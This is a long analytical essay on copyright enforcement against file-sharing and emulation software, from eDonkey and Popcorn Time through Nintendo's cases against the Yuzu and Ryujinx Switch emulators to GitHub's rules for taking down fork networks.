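Purpose explains less about eDonkey2000 and eMule. MetaMachine, another New York company, released eDonkey2000 in 2000 and made money from advertising and a paid version. In 2002 volunteers led by a German programmer began eMule because they were dissatisfied with the original client. They wrote their own code and published it under the GPL, so eMule was a substitute for eDonkey2000 rather than a fork. Users of either program could search the same servers and download from one another, so they had access to the same files. There is little reason to think that eMule's users were more law-abiding.

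After the Grokster decision, the record industry sent MetaMachine a letter demanding that it stop. Sam Yagan, the company's president, told a Senate committee in September 2005 that it would give in. Because the new rule depended on a company's intentions, he expected a long, expensive trial that MetaMachine could not afford even if it was in the right. A year later the company agreed to pay $30 million, stop distributing eDonkey2000 and take steps to prevent people from sharing files with copies they already had. eMule remained available and volunteers kept working on it, although new versions became rare after 2010.

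No court compared the two projects' purposes. MetaMachine had executives to negotiate with and income to lose, while the eMule volunteers had little money and a leader in a country where an American judgment would have been harder to enforce. These differences explain the outcome at least as well as what the two projects said about piracy, although eMule's lack of commercial advertising would also have left a plaintiff without useful evidence.

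The case of BitTorrent, Inc. helps distinguish the effect of a program's purpose from the effects of its maker's income and location. The company was founded by Bram Cohen, who had invented the BitTorrent protocol, and was based in San Francisco. It distributed µTorrent, a proprietary client with well over 100 million users, which later carried advertising. The company was therefore as easy to find as Lime Wire LLC, and its income grew with use. But it presented its software as a general way to move large files, and in 2005 Cohen agreed with the film studios to remove links to pirated films from the company's search site. The record industry's trade association wrote to the company in 2015 asking it to help block infringing files, but no lawsuit to shut down µTorrent followed.

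The comparison between LimeWire and µTorrent is the best evidence that promotion mattered in its own right. It is imperfect because the programs also worked differently. LimeWire searched users' computers directly, while µTorrent mostly relied on outside websites, which made it easier for BitTorrent, Inc. to distance itself from what people downloaded.

### Torrent clients after *Cox v. Sony*

Volunteers have developed qBittorrent and Transmission, two open-source torrent clients, since the mid-2000s. Both projects describe their programs as general tools for transferring files. Neither project depends on advertising, and neither program opens with a list of films. The distinction from banned programs is not absolute, because qBittorrent has an optional search function that, once the user sets it up, can query outside torrent sites, some of them full of pirated material. Still, no court is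 known to have held either project liable for its users' infringement.

The developers surely know that many people use torrent clients for piracy. Until 2026 that knowledge carried some legal risk. For more than fifty years, American appeal courts had recognised contributory infringement when someone knew of infringing activity and materially contributed to it. The Betamax rule gave product makers a defence, but the justices in the Grokster case could not agree on how much lawful use a file-sharing program needed. Three doubted that Grokster had shown enough, Breyer and two others thought it had, and the remaining three did not say.

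The Supreme Court's decision in *Cox v. Sony* ended liability based on knowledge and material contribution, at least on a literal reading. Cox, an internet provider, had received more than 163,000 notices about users' infringement in 2013 and 2014. Ochoa reports that Cox cut off only 32 subscribers for repeat infringement in that period but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies and other copyright owners $1 billion. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, and seven joined the opinion by Justice Clarence Thomas that limited such liability to inducement and tailoring. A provider tailors its service to infringement if the service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful uses.

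Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought this rule too narrow. They would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, but found no proof that Cox intended to help anyone infringe.

The new rule matters most to a client's developers after they receive a complaint. Under the older standard, a studio could send them a letter listing films that people were sharing through their program, then try to argue that they knew about specific infringements and were still contributing to them. After *Cox*, the letter should make no difference unless the studio can also show inducement or tailoring. Ochoa points out that Thomas barely considered the difference between a product and a service, but that difference favours the developers here because Cox could disconnect a known infringer, whereas people who release a free program usually have no further dealings with its users.

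The *Cox* ruling would not have protected LimeWire, because the company's advertisements and tests would still prove inducement. Ochoa expects copyright owners to now bring more claims of inducement and of vicarious liability, a doctrine *Cox* did not change. Vicarious liability applies to someone who has the right and ability to control an infringement and benefits from it financially. Napster ran the index through which its users found songs, so it was exposed to such a claim. A volunteer who publishes a torrent client, earns nothing and operates no servers is much less exposed.

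Torrent clients probably survived the twenty years before *Cox* was decided because of the Betamax rule and the lack of evidence for inducement.

### Popcorn Time and its forks

Popcorn Time was a torrent client that presented films as a screen of posters. When a user clicked on a poster, the program found the torrent, downloaded the pieces roughly in order and began playing the film before the download had finished. Most of the catalogue was recent films that nobody had permission to distribute by torrent, and journalists called the program a Netflix for pirates. A small group of developers in Buenos Aires released it in early 2014. It was free and carried no advertising, and the developers stressed that they stored no films themselves.

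Popcorn Time used the same protocol as Transmission but had a very different purpose. Plaintiffs in a Grokster-style case against it would have lacked the evidence about income, but they could have used the program itself as evidence of promotion, since its opening screen invited people to watch unlicensed films. The developers closed the project that March, within weeks of its release, and said they wanted to move on with their lives. Internal film industry emails leaked later that year described the closure as a victory for the studios' trade association.

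Other people had copied the code by then, and forks appeared within days. They kept the original's posters, catalogue and purpose, but two of them outlasted it and were still popular more than a year later, so purpose did not decide how long a tool lasted. One used the address popcorntime.io, and several of the people behind it lived in Canada. In October 2015 the studios obtained a Canadian court injunction against three of them, and the site closed. Its main rival, whose operators remained anonymous, stayed online, and other volunteers revived the popcorntime.io code the following year. One of the best-known versions lasted until January 2022, when its operators closed it and cited a long decline in public interest.

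Purpose still explains why the studios went after Popcorn Time and left Transmission alone, but not why the Popcorn Time forks met different fates, because they all had much the same purpose. The more obvious difference was whether the studios could identify the people responsible and take them to court, as it had been with LimeWire Pirate Edition. This only partly explains why the first project closed. Its developers lived outside the United States and stopped without a court order, so their willingness to keep going mattered too.

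Promoting a program could be riskier than distributing it. In 2018 a Danish court gave a suspended prison sentence to a man who ran popcorntime.dk, a website that explained how to get and use Popcorn Time. He had not written the program and did not host it, and anonymous operators elsewhere were still distributing it.

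## What made Yuzu and Ryujinx easier targets than other emulators

Yuzu's developers had registered a company in Rhode Island, so Nintendo knew whom to sue, whereas the people behind Popcorn Time's most durable forks stayed anonymous. About seven months after that company settled, Nintendo pressured the lead developer of Ryujinx, the other main Switch emulator, into closing the project without a lawsuit. Emulators for Nintendo's older consoles mostly fared better, including one that had once raised as much money each month as Yuzu.

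### Reverse engineering and decryption keys

Developers write a console's games for its processor, graphics chip and system software, so the games won't run on an ordinary PC. An emulator is a program that imitates those parts. It translates the game's instructions for the console's processor into instructions the PC can carry out. When the game calls on the system software to draw a scene or read a button press, the emulator does the equivalent job on the PC. The user supplies the game, usually as a ROM, a file copied from a disc or cartridge.

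Manufacturers rarely publish detailed designs of their consoles, so emulator developers rely on reverse engineering, which means studying a finished product to learn how it works. The leading American ruling on this, *Sony Computer Entertainment v. Connectix Corporation*, concerns Virtual Game Station, Connectix's software for playing PlayStation games on a Macintosh. Judge Canby (2000) described how Connectix's engineers bought a PlayStation and copied the BIOS, the console's built-in system software, from a chip inside. They ran the BIOS on simulated hardware and watched the signals it sent. Where that was not enough, they translated parts of it back into readable code. They then wrote their own BIOS, and the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

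Sony sued in January 1999 and won a preliminary injunction, but the appeal court reversed it. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not the functions it performs, and Connectix could not study those functions without copying the BIOS. The court held that this copying was fair use. It accepted that Sony might lose some console sales, but it considered the Virtual Game Station a "legitimate competitor" and held that copyright gave Sony no monopoly over devices that play its games. Sony bought the program in 2001 and discontinued it.

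Sony did not encrypt PlayStation games, so Connectix needed no decryption key, and the court did not have to consider Section 1201. Nintendo does encrypt Switch games. According to Nintendo of America's *Complaint* (2024) against Yuzu's company, each game comes with its own encrypted key. A Switch contains the secret keys that unlock the game's key, and it decrypts the game during play. Yuzu did the same decryption on a PC, using console keys that the user supplied.

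Whether that is illegal depends largely on whether an emulator is "primarily designed" to circumvent. Pierre Bourdon, a former developer of the GameCube and Wii emulator Dolphin who blogs as delroth, wrote in 2023 that the answer was not obvious and that console makers had gone more than 15 years without asking a court to decide it. He thought a ruling against emulators on this point would make emulating any console with encrypted games pretty much illegal.

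A judge who followed Kaplan's DeCSS ruling could hold that an emulator's decryption code is a circumvention tool, whatever the rest of the program does. But DeCSS did little except decrypt films. Most of an emulator's code imitates a console, so its developers have a much better claim that decryption is only a step towards another purpose.

### Nintendo's case against Tropic Haze

Nintendo sued Tropic Haze LLC, the company that owned and developed Yuzu, on February 26, 2024. Tropic Haze was a Rhode Island company, so a federal court there clearly had jurisdiction, and Nintendo avoided the problem that had defeated DVD CCA's attempt to sue Matthew Pavlovich in California. The complaint gives Nintendo's account, and Tropic Haze settled before presenting its own in court.

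Yuzu was free to download, but Tropic Haze sold early access to new versions through monthly subscriptions on Patreon. Nintendo of America said it had over 7,000 subscribers and earned about $30,000 a month from them. A paid Android version had earned at least another $50,000 since May 2023. Tropic Haze used some of the money to pay a network of programmers, who released updates every week and sometimes every day.

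Nintendo's most striking evidence concerned *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom*, which it released on May 12, 2023. Pirated copies had circulated since May 1, and Nintendo counted more than a million successful downloads by May 10. Yuzu's Patreon membership doubled between May 1 and the release. Nintendo inferred that thousands of people had paid for early access to Yuzu so they could play the leaked game.

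The figures do not quite prove that, because the million downloads are not a count of Yuzu users. Only a little over 20 percent of the download links mentioned emulation. Nintendo also acknowledges in its complaint that Yuzu's lead developer, Bunnei, banned discussion of emulating the game on the project's chat server, and that outsiders used the open-source code to make modified versions that could run it. Nintendo presented the ban as evidence that Bunnei knew what users were doing, but a defence lawyer would have presented it as an attempt to discourage them.

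The developers' own statements were harder to defend. When a user complained that setting up Yuzu was complicated, Bunnei described the manual steps and added that "users probably just pirate a yuzu folder with everything". A guide on the project's website told users they needed a hackable Switch and linked to third-party tools for extracting its keys and games. Bunnei had announced that several major Nintendo games were playable on the day they came out. A progress report for June 2023 named *Tears of the Kingdom* as by far the most played game on Yuzu, which also showed that the team collected data on what people played.

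Nintendo made five claims. Two were for supplying a circumvention tool, and a third was for the developers' own circumvention when they tested games. The other two were ordinary copyright claims, one for games the developers had copied and one for copying by Yuzu's users. Nintendo argued that Tropic Haze had knowingly contributed to the users' infringement and had also induced it. Since *Cox v. Sony* in 2026, the first argument would probably fail, but that decision does not affect the claims about supplying a tool.

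Those claims did not require Nintendo to prove that Yuzu made money or that anyone had played a leaked game. If Yuzu was primarily designed to circumvent, distributing it was illegal even if it was free and every user owned the games. Nintendo also alleged that there was "no lawful way" to play Switch games on Yuzu, because even someone who had bought a game had no permission to decrypt it on a PC. The evidence about money, the leak and Bunnei's remarks helped Nintendo argue inducement and wilful violation, and it made Tropic Haze look much less like a group of hobbyists.

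It also raised the possible cost of losing. Nintendo asked for the maximum statutory damages for each act of supplying the tool. People had downloaded the free Android version from Google Play more than a million times, so if a court had counted each download separately, even the minimum award would have been over $200 million.

### A judgment without a trial

The two sides filed a joint motion to settle on March 4, and Chief Judge John McConnell of the US District Court for the District of Rhode Island signed the *Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction* (2024) two days later. Tropic Haze agreed to pay $2.4 million, equal to 80 months of Patreon income at $30,000 a month, which is longer than Yuzu had existed.

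The injunction barred Tropic Haze and its members from:

- distributing Yuzu or any of its source code,
- distributing any other software that circumvents Nintendo's protection measures, and
- setting up new companies or transferring assets to get round the order.

They also had to give Nintendo the domain yuzu-emu.org and, if Nintendo chose, delete their copies of Yuzu and the tools they had used with it. The order applied to them worldwide. Outsiders had to obey it only if they acted in concert with the company, as in Corley's case.

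At the joint request of both parties, the judge found that Yuzu is primarily designed to circumvent, and that distributing software that ordinarily works only with unauthorised keys violates Section 1201. These findings address the question that Bourdon had called open, but nobody argued that decryption was a small part of Yuzu or that the exception for making programs work together applied, and no appeal court reviewed the result. PC Gamer's *Switch emulator Yuzu is dead* pointed out that a settlement before trial would not determine how courts decided later emulation cases, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2024) told its clients that the case was not binding precedent.

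The earlier judgments that Nintendo cited in its complaint concerned devices and software for breaking into the Switch itself, so none of them established that an emulator was illegal.

Both sides had reasons to avoid a trial. PC Gamer noted that even a win could have cost Yuzu's developers years of legal fees. Nintendo risked a ruling that decryption was merely a necessary step in emulation, which would have protected other emulators as well as Yuzu. By settling, Nintendo got a signed judgment that adopted its theory.

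Nintendo soon treated that judgment as though it had won the legal argument. In November 2024 it sued a man who had streamed pirated Switch games before their release, claiming that the Yuzu case had established that decrypting games with unauthorised keys was illegal (TorrentFreak, *Nintendo Sues Emulator Gamer Who Streamed Pirated Games Before Release*). TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Easily Kills 4,238 Switch Emu Repos on Yuzu Lawsuit Anniversary* (2025) found the judgment quoted in a takedown notice against copies of Ryujinx, and concluded that the case had changed perceptions of emulators without changing the law. A code host assessing such a notice can find a federal judgment that supports Nintendo, but no comparable ruling in favour of a Switch emulator.

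### How Citra closed along with Yuzu

The settlement also ended Citra, an emulator for Nintendo's 3DS handheld, although Nintendo had made no claim about it. Nintendo of America mentioned Citra only when describing Bunnei's career, as an earlier project that Bunnei had led and that was still widely available. Citra does not appear in the judgment.

Citra closed because it shared developers with Yuzu. Total Gaming Network attributes the closure to a clause that made Tropic Haze's members give up any other website or system they controlled that involved Nintendo's intellectual property. Even without that clause, the ban on distributing other circumvention software would have made it risky for them to continue Citra. Their closing statement announced the end of Yuzu and of "yuzu's support of Citra", and said that their projects could circumvent Nintendo's protection and had "led to extensive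 piracy". Nintendo therefore stopped the team's work on a second emulator without having to prove anything about it.

### A private agreement with one developer

After Yuzu closed, Ryujinx was the leading Switch emulator still in development. Its contributors were still adding code on the morning of October 1, 2024, but the project ended five hours later, according to Read Only Memo's *And then there were none, as a Nintendo 'threat' drives Ryujinx offline* (2024). According to an announcement on the project's chat server, Nintendo had "offered an agreement" to gdkchan, the founder and lead developer, to stop work and remove everything gdkchan controlled.

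The terms are still secret, but another Ryujinx developer called the approach "clearly a threat" and said the agreement "can't have been in any way beneficial" to gdkchan. That wording suggests that the developer was guessing from the outcome and had not seen the document. Engadget's *Switch emulator Ryujinx is kaput after Nintendo pressure* (2024) reported that installed copies would keep working although the repository was gone. TorrentFreak reported that Ryujinx's web domains passed to Nintendo in November, which suggests that gdkchan had made a formal agreement and not just promised to stop.

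Ryujinx was much less of a business than Yuzu. It could play about 3,400 games, but TechPowerUp put its Patreon following at just over 500 people. No public evidence against it compares with Bunnei's remarks.

Ryujinx was vulnerable because it depended on one developer, gdkchan. The colleague who described the threat credited gdkchan with most of the emulator's greatest accomplishments, and Read Only Memo found little interest among the main contributors in continuing alone. gdkchan also controlled the project's GitHub account, and its removal erased months or years of unfinished work, including partly working versions for iPhones and Android phones. The published source code survived elsewhere, but Nintendo needed to persuade only one developer to stop the original project.

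gdkchan lived in Brazil. Read Only Memo had earlier suggested that this might explain why Nintendo sued Yuzu's company and left Ryujinx alone, since a foreign lawsuit would be harder to bring and less rewarding. The agreement showed that distance offered less protection than it seemed to. It may still have affected Nintendo's choice of method, because a private approach does not require a court with jurisdiction over the developer.

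### Dolphin, Cemu and RPCS3

Dolphin lost only its planned release on Steam, Valve's online shop for PC games. According to the developers' account, *What Happened to Dolphin on Steam?* (Dolphin Emulator, 2023, reposted in full by T0@st on a hardware news site), Valve's lawyers asked Nintendo about the release after it was announced. A lawyer for Nintendo replied that Dolphin violated Section 1201 and asked Valve not to release it. Valve then told the developers to reach an agreement with Nintendo. They thought that was impossible and gave up on Steam.

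Nintendo did not send a formal takedown notice, demand anything of Dolphin's developers or sue. Dolphin stayed available on its own website, and the developers kept some of the features they had built for the Steam version.

Dolphin was arguably more exposed than Yuzu in one respect, because its code had included the Wii's decryption key for more than 15 years, while Yuzu's users had to find their own keys. Dolphin's developers had consulted a lawyer and refused to remove the key. They argued that only a tiny part of Dolphin's code dealt with circumvention, that GameCube games were not encrypted, and that people also used Dolphin to play home-made games. They also relied on the exception for making independently written programs work with other programs, and believed it also allowed them to share the key. No court has ruled on any of these arguments. Some would have been weaker for Yuzu,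 which ran only Switch games.

In the same statement, the developers wrote that Nintendo had never used the anti-circumvention rule to challenge an emulator in court. Seven months later, Nintendo sued Tropic Haze on much the same theory its lawyer had set out in the letter to Valve. Nintendo evidently thought the theory covered both programs, but it sued only Yuzu's developers.

Cemu, an emulator for the Wii U, had even more in common with Yuzu. When Nintendo released *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* for the Switch and the Wii U in March 2017, Cemu's developers worked quickly to get the Wii U version running. By May they had almost 8,000 Patreon backers and an income of $34,000 a month, according to Nintendo Life's *Cemu Wii U Emulator Version 1.7.5 Shows Daunting Progress With Zelda* (2017). One YouTuber, apparently a backer, was already using the latest version to show the game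 in high resolution. PC Gamer's *Here's why Wii U emulator Cemu going open source* (2022) gives a lower but still large peak of $25,000 a month. Cemu's source code was also secret until 2022, so outsiders could not check whether it contained anything of Nintendo's. Even so, PC Gamer wrote, "Nintendo never came knocking".

RPCS3, an open-source PlayStation 3 emulator, did attract a complaint about its funding. In 2017 its developers were receiving over $3,000 a month through Patreon, and Atlus, the publisher of *Persona 5*, asked Patreon to remove their page. GamesIndustry.biz's *Atlus US file DMCA takedown against Patreon-funded PS3 emulator* quotes Atlus as conceding that the emulator itself did not infringe its rights but objecting that the developers had made its game playable. PC Gamer's *Persona 5 emulator targeted by Atlus DMCA takedown notice* reports that Patreon refused, saying the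 page did not infringe either. *Atlus tries, fails to take down Patreon for PS3 emulator via DMCA* (Wawro, 2017) reports that Atlus confirmed the attempt.

Atlus had also complained that users had to circumvent its copy protection to run *Persona 5* on the emulator. Techdirt's *How Can A Video Game Company DMCA A Patreon Page* argued that the demand might be legitimate under Section 1201, even though the page copied nothing from the game.

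### Why Nintendo chose these two

In January 2025 Koji Nishiura, deputy general manager of Nintendo's intellectual property department, told an audience in Tokyo that an emulator is not illegal in itself. Automaton's *Nintendo's attorney weighs in on what makes emulators illegal* (2025) reports that he said Nintendo had sued or warned the makers of several Switch emulators because their programs disabled its protection measures. That legal ground doesn't explain why Nintendo chose those targets, because Dolphin decrypts Wii games and Nintendo says it breaks the same law.

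Yuzu's income made the project more worth suing and easier to portray as a business built on piracy, but it probably wasn't what first drew Nintendo's attention. Cemu had earned as much as Yuzu without being sued, and Nintendo pursued Ryujinx even though it had far fewer backers. Many developers nonetheless concluded that money was the trigger. The day after the Yuzu settlement, the maker of Drastic, an emulator for the older Nintendo DS, made the app free and publicly denied any financial motive, according to Wilson Sonsini.

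A better explanation is that Yuzu and Ryujinx ran games for the console Nintendo was still selling. Ryujinx made headlines in September 2024 for running another new *Zelda* game, just before the agreement. Cemu could also run a new game in 2017, but only the version for the Wii U, which Nintendo had stopped making. UltraHLE, an earlier emulator, fits this explanation less well. It could run *Ocarina of Time* in 1999, while the Nintendo 64 was still current, and PC Gamer's *The ethics of emulation* notes that Nintendo talked about legal action but never took any. However, UltraHLE's developers closed their website within days, so Nintendo had less reason to sue.

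Read Only Memo went further and guessed that Nintendo's real aim was to prevent early emulation of the Switch 2, then unannounced. It expected the new console's hardware to resemble the old one's, which would make an existing emulator fairly easy to adapt. By late October 2026, a descendant of Yuzu called Eden-NX2 could run some Switch 2 games, which suggests that this technical prediction was sound. No published document or statement from Nintendo confirms the motive, and Nintendo would have had good reason to protect its Switch sales even without a new console coming.

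There is better evidence for why the two projects shut down so quickly once Nintendo targeted them. Tropic Haze, Yuzu's developer, was an American company with a steady income. It had made awkward remarks in public and faced damages it could not have paid. One developer did much of the work on Ryujinx and could shut down its repository. Cemu also depended on a single developer for most of its history, so it might have been just as easy to stop if Nintendo had tried.

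## How GitHub's rule on forks decides which copies come down

When the developers of Yuzu and Ryujinx stopped work, thousands of copies of their code remained on GitHub. Nintendo removed almost 13,000 of these copies with three notices in 2024 and 2025, because GitHub had recorded them as forks and will sometimes disable a whole fork network over one complaint. Identical code that someone had uploaded separately or kept on another host stayed online.

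### From automatic removal to a sworn statement

GitHub's software links each parent repository and its forks in a network. Originally, disabling one repository in the network disabled all the others, so a developer who had forked a project and rewritten much of it could lose that work over a complaint about the parent. GitHub changed this in 2014. According to GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, the company would disable a fork only if a takedown notice identified it, and would split up the network to keep the other forks online.

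A few months earlier, according to TorrentFreak, the film studios' trade association had sent a notice that effectively ended Popcorn Time's presence on GitHub. In *GitHub Promises To Alert Users To DMCA Notices Before Taking Content Down*, Techdirt objected that the Popcorn Time repositories contained none of the studios' copyrighted material. It welcomed the new rule because it would spare forks that did not infringe.

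GitHub says it treats forks separately because they belong to different users, who may have changed the code substantially, hold a different licence or be making fair use of it. It expects the complainant to investigate forks and does not do so itself.

That is a lot of work when a project has thousands of forks, and people can make new ones before GitHub processes a notice. By early 2021 the policy had exceptions for both problems. *Update content/github/site-policy/dmca-takedown-policy.md* (literarytea, 2021), a February 22 edit to GitHub's documentation, added the reason for including newly made forks. In March GitHub began marking which published notices it had applied to entire fork networks.

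The rule now works like this:

1. If a notice names only the parent, GitHub disables the parent and leaves its forks online.
2. If the notice also names particular forks, GitHub disables those forks too.
3. If people are actively forking the repository, and the notice names every fork that exists when the complainant sends it, GitHub applies a valid claim to the whole network as it stands on the day of processing. Forks made in the meantime come down as well, because they probably contain the same material.
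4. If the network has more than 100 repositories, the complainant can skip the list. The complainant must instead swear to having reviewed a representative number of forks and to believing that "all or most" of the network infringes as much as the parent does. GitHub may then disable the entire network.

The policy does not specify how many forks count as a representative number. The word "may" lets GitHub refuse such requests, but it has granted them for several complainants. One notice from Tencent, a Chinese technology company, brought down 4,195 repositories, according to Notebookcheck's *Nintendo targeted 401 Switch emulator repositories through GitHub’s fork-network rule*.

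### Nintendo's notices from 2024 to 2026

In March 2024, just after the Yuzu settlement, Nintendo was getting dozens of repositories removed at a time. In May it sent a single notice that brought down 8,535 copies of Yuzu, equal to more than a quarter of the 31,151 repositories removed from GitHub in all of 2024 (TorrentFreak, *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*, 2025).

Nintendo acted against copies of Ryujinx on GitHub on February 26, 2025, a year after suing Yuzu's developers. The original Ryujinx repository had been gone since October, but when an owner deletes a public repository, GitHub makes one of the forks the new parent and keeps the rest of the network together. Nintendo named nine repositories in one notice, and GitHub disabled a network of 4,238. It named three in another, and GitHub disabled 113. In a note quoted by TorrentFreak, GitHub said it disabled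 the larger network because it had more than 100 repositories and Nintendo had alleged that all or most of them infringed to the same extent.

The 2026 notices reached far fewer copies. Notebookcheck, Video Games Chronicle's *Nintendo wipes out 400 more Switch emulator repositories on GitHub* and My Nintendo News' *Nintendo has taken down hundreds of repositories targeting Switch emulators* (2026) report most of the figures for that year.

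| Date | Target | Repositories affected |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Yuzu | 8,535 |
| February 2025 | Ryujinx, larger network | 4,238 |
| February 2025 | Ryujinx, smaller network | 113 |
| February 2026 | Thirteen emulators | 218 |
| August 2026 | Suyu | 311 |
| August 2026 | Six notices against other emulators | 90 |
| November 2026 | Picofly modchip firmware | 144 |
| November 2026 | Citron Neo | 71 |

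The numbers fell even though Nintendo had more emulators to remove. The Escapist (2026) counted at least 12 targets in 2026, up from two main ones earlier. The figure of 8,535 Yuzu repositories also overstates the number of rival emulators. *Forking Without Clicking* (Pietri, Rousseau and Zacchiroli, 2020), a study of how to identify forks, points out that code hosts encourage people to make a fork even to suggest a one-line change. Many of these forks see little further development, so a large removal may consist mostly of copies that nobody was working on.

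The February 2026 notice listed thirteen emulators, including Yuzu and Ryujinx, forks such as Suyu, Sudachi, Eden and Ryubing, and the independent Skyline. GitHub acts on the repositories that a notice reports, so naming an emulator does not bring down every copy of it. Suyu still had a network of 311 repositories six months after the notice. GitHub had also removed Suyu repositories in 2024.

Nintendo sent all seven August notices on August 17, according to Hitmarker's *Nintendo wipes out 400+ Switch emulator repositories on GitHub*. The usual total of 401 removals is slightly uncertain because GitHub published its own counts for only four of the notices. Those counts come to 362 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *Nintendo Wipes Out 400+ Switch Emulator Repos in Single-Day GitHub Sweep*. The other 39 are repositories that Nintendo named in the remaining three notices. Some of the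 August targets now lead to a "not found" page, which suggests that their owners deleted them after GitHub got in touch.

Only Suyu's network was large enough for the 100-repository rule. Skyline, an Android emulator whose developers had quit in 2023, had a network of 29 repositories. GitHub still disabled all of them, so Nintendo had probably listed every fork. Four of the other notices concerned copies of Yuzu, each with a different parent. Either these copies had been outside the network that GitHub disabled in 2024, or people had posted them since.

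In every August notice, Nintendo cited the Yuzu judgment and a newer one against Jesse Keighin, a streamer it had sued in November 2024. In 2025 a court ordered Keighin to pay $17,500, but this was a default judgment, entered because he did not respond, so it did not test the case against emulators either.

In November Nintendo extended the same approach to hardware, targeting repositories for Picofly, a modchip that people solder into a Switch to get past its security checks. *Nintendo's War On Switch Modchip Hacks Just Wiped Out 144 GitHub Repos* (Velasco, 2026) explains that the repositories supplied the firmware the chip needs (software that runs on the chip). Nintendo cited the criminal case against members of Team Xecuter, the group that included Gary Bowser. Parker thought this was Nintendo's first such notice against modchip firmware.

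Parker put the November total at roughly 217 repositories across four notices. Picofly and Citron Neo account for 215 of them, so the other two notices, both aimed at Yuzu, removed only about two repositories in total. Nintendo still had to write each notice and explain the circumvention, much as it had done to get 8,535 repositories removed.

### Copies that GitHub's records do not connect

When GitHub disables a fork network, it follows its own records of which repositories were forked from which. A re-upload isn't in those records, even if it has the same files and history as a fork made with GitHub's button, so a complainant has to name it separately.

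The code itself can still reveal the connection. Developers save their changes in steps called commits. Git, the program that most repositories use to track changes, gives each commit an identifier calculated from its contents and the history before it. If the same identifier appears in two repositories, they almost certainly share part of their history, even if they are on different hosts. Pietri and colleagues used this fact to compare three definitions of a fork:

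- **Forge fork.** The host's own records show that someone made the repository by forking another one.
- **Shared-commit fork.** The two repositories have at least one commit in common.
- **Shared-root fork.** At some point in their histories, the two repositories contained exactly the same complete set of files and folders. They need not share any commits, so this definition includes copies that someone made without the history.

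They applied these definitions to 41.4 million non-empty GitHub repositories, using GitHub's records for the first and Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, for the other two. They found 18.5 million forks using GitHub's records, 20.1 million using shared commits, and 25.3 million using shared sets of files. GitHub's records therefore omitted between 1.6 million and 6.8 million forks, depending on the definition, or roughly 4 to 16 percent of the repositories studied.

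These figures cover software of every kind, and most people who made the unrecorded copies were probably not trying to avoid a takedown. The Linux kernel's developers, for example, do most of their work outside GitHub, so GitHub's records do not link several complete copies of the kernel to its main repository there. The share of unrecorded copies may be higher for a tool facing legal action, because its supporters have a reason to keep their copies separate.

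GitHub could in principle search for shared commits whenever it removes a repository, but it would need to limit how far it followed them. If one repository combines code from two unrelated projects, it shares commits with both, so a search that follows every connection would put all three in one network. Pietri and colleagues found this pattern often. Their largest shared-commit network was 17 times as large as the largest network in GitHub's records, and their largest shared-root network was 157 times as large.

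The problem mostly disappeared when the researchers grouped repositories only if every member shared history with every other. The largest group was then about as big as the largest network in GitHub's records. A search limited to direct matches with the removed repository would avoid many false connections, but a shared commit would not prove that the current version of the code breaks the law. The researchers were not sure how well their definitions matched what developers would call a fork.

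GitHub forbids users to re-post exactly the same content after a takedown unless they go through its dispute process. A user who uploads a removed emulator again therefore risks losing the new copy and perhaps the account. But the policy leaves it to copyright owners to find infringing copies.

### Copies on other systems

A notice to GitHub has even less effect on a project that keeps its code somewhere else. The February 2026 notice took down only Eden's releases page, Nintendo Life reported, because Eden's source code was not on GitHub. Ryubing, a fork of Ryujinx, had moved off GitHub after an earlier notice, Read Only Memo reported.

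Eden's team chose to keep its code elsewhere, but automated systems can also preserve copies of a program without anyone choosing to save it. Bae and Yagemann (2026) measured this in *Beyond Takedown* with malicious software written in the programming language Go. Go developers share reusable packages of code called modules, many of them on GitHub. By default, Go's tools download modules through a proxy server run by Google. The proxy stores copies of the versions people request, so that programs that depend on a module can still be built if its original repository disappears.

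In 2025 attackers copied legitimate Go modules, added code that downloaded malware, and posted the results on GitHub under their own accounts. In one of two searches for these modules, Bae and Yagemann looked through GitHub by hand from March to June 2025 and found 2,113 malicious repositories. They worked partly from accounts that had starred known malicious repositories, checking what else those accounts had endorsed.

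The researchers then collected 12.3 million records from the public index of module versions that pass through Google's proxy. They kept modules that first appeared after the start of March 2025 and shared a name with a module from another owner, which left 60,232 candidates. They wrote a scanner to find hidden commands that download a program and run it immediately. It flagged 2,297 modules, and they removed eight false alarms by hand, leaving 2,289.

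Months of manual searching on GitHub had found only 390 of those 2,289, plus 1,723 repositories that were not in the proxy data, so neither method found them all. The attackers' modules were effectively re-uploads of other people's work with malware added. A rights holder looking for re-uploads of an emulator would face a similar search, although the emulator's name would often make them easier to find.

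Bae and Yagemann used two tests to see whether modules outlasted their repositories:

- **Modules already gone from GitHub.** Of the 390 that both methods had found, 74 had disappeared from GitHub by June. In July, the researchers could still download all 74 from the proxy.
- **Modules that were gone later.** By August, 1,586 of the 2,289 were no longer visible on GitHub. The researchers had downloaded 1,577 of these, or 99.4 percent, from the proxy in July. They had obtained the other nine directly from GitHub.

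The result for the 74 modules is stronger evidence, even though the number is much smaller, because the repositories had disappeared before the researchers tried the proxy. The 99.4 percent figure comes from downloads made in July, when some repositories may still have been online, and the researchers did not systematically check the proxy again after August. Some attackers may also have deleted their own repositories, so the disappearances were not necessarily all takedowns by GitHub.

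The proxy copies were not permanent. After Bae and Yagemann reported their findings, GitHub removed 684 malicious repositories that were still online, and Google's Go team dealt with 1,377 module versions on the proxy. Google could act centrally because it ran the proxy, and it had little reason to defend malware. Nintendo could not get copies of Yuzu removed by writing to Google, because the Go proxy does not distribute emulators written in other languages, and people who keep copies of Yuzu usually want to preserve them.

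### Lawful forks in the same network

The 100-repository rule can also take down lawful forks, because the complainant has to believe only that "all or most" of the forks infringe. In a network of 8,535 repositories, 4,267 could be lawful and that statement would still be true, yet GitHub could disable the whole network.

Some owners may get no warning. Before GitHub disabled the larger Ryujinx network, it contacted the owners of the nine repositories Nintendo had named, according to TorrentFreak. TorrentFreak did not mention any warning to the owners of the other 4,229. There is no public evidence that many of the forks in this network were harmless, but GitHub did not check each one.

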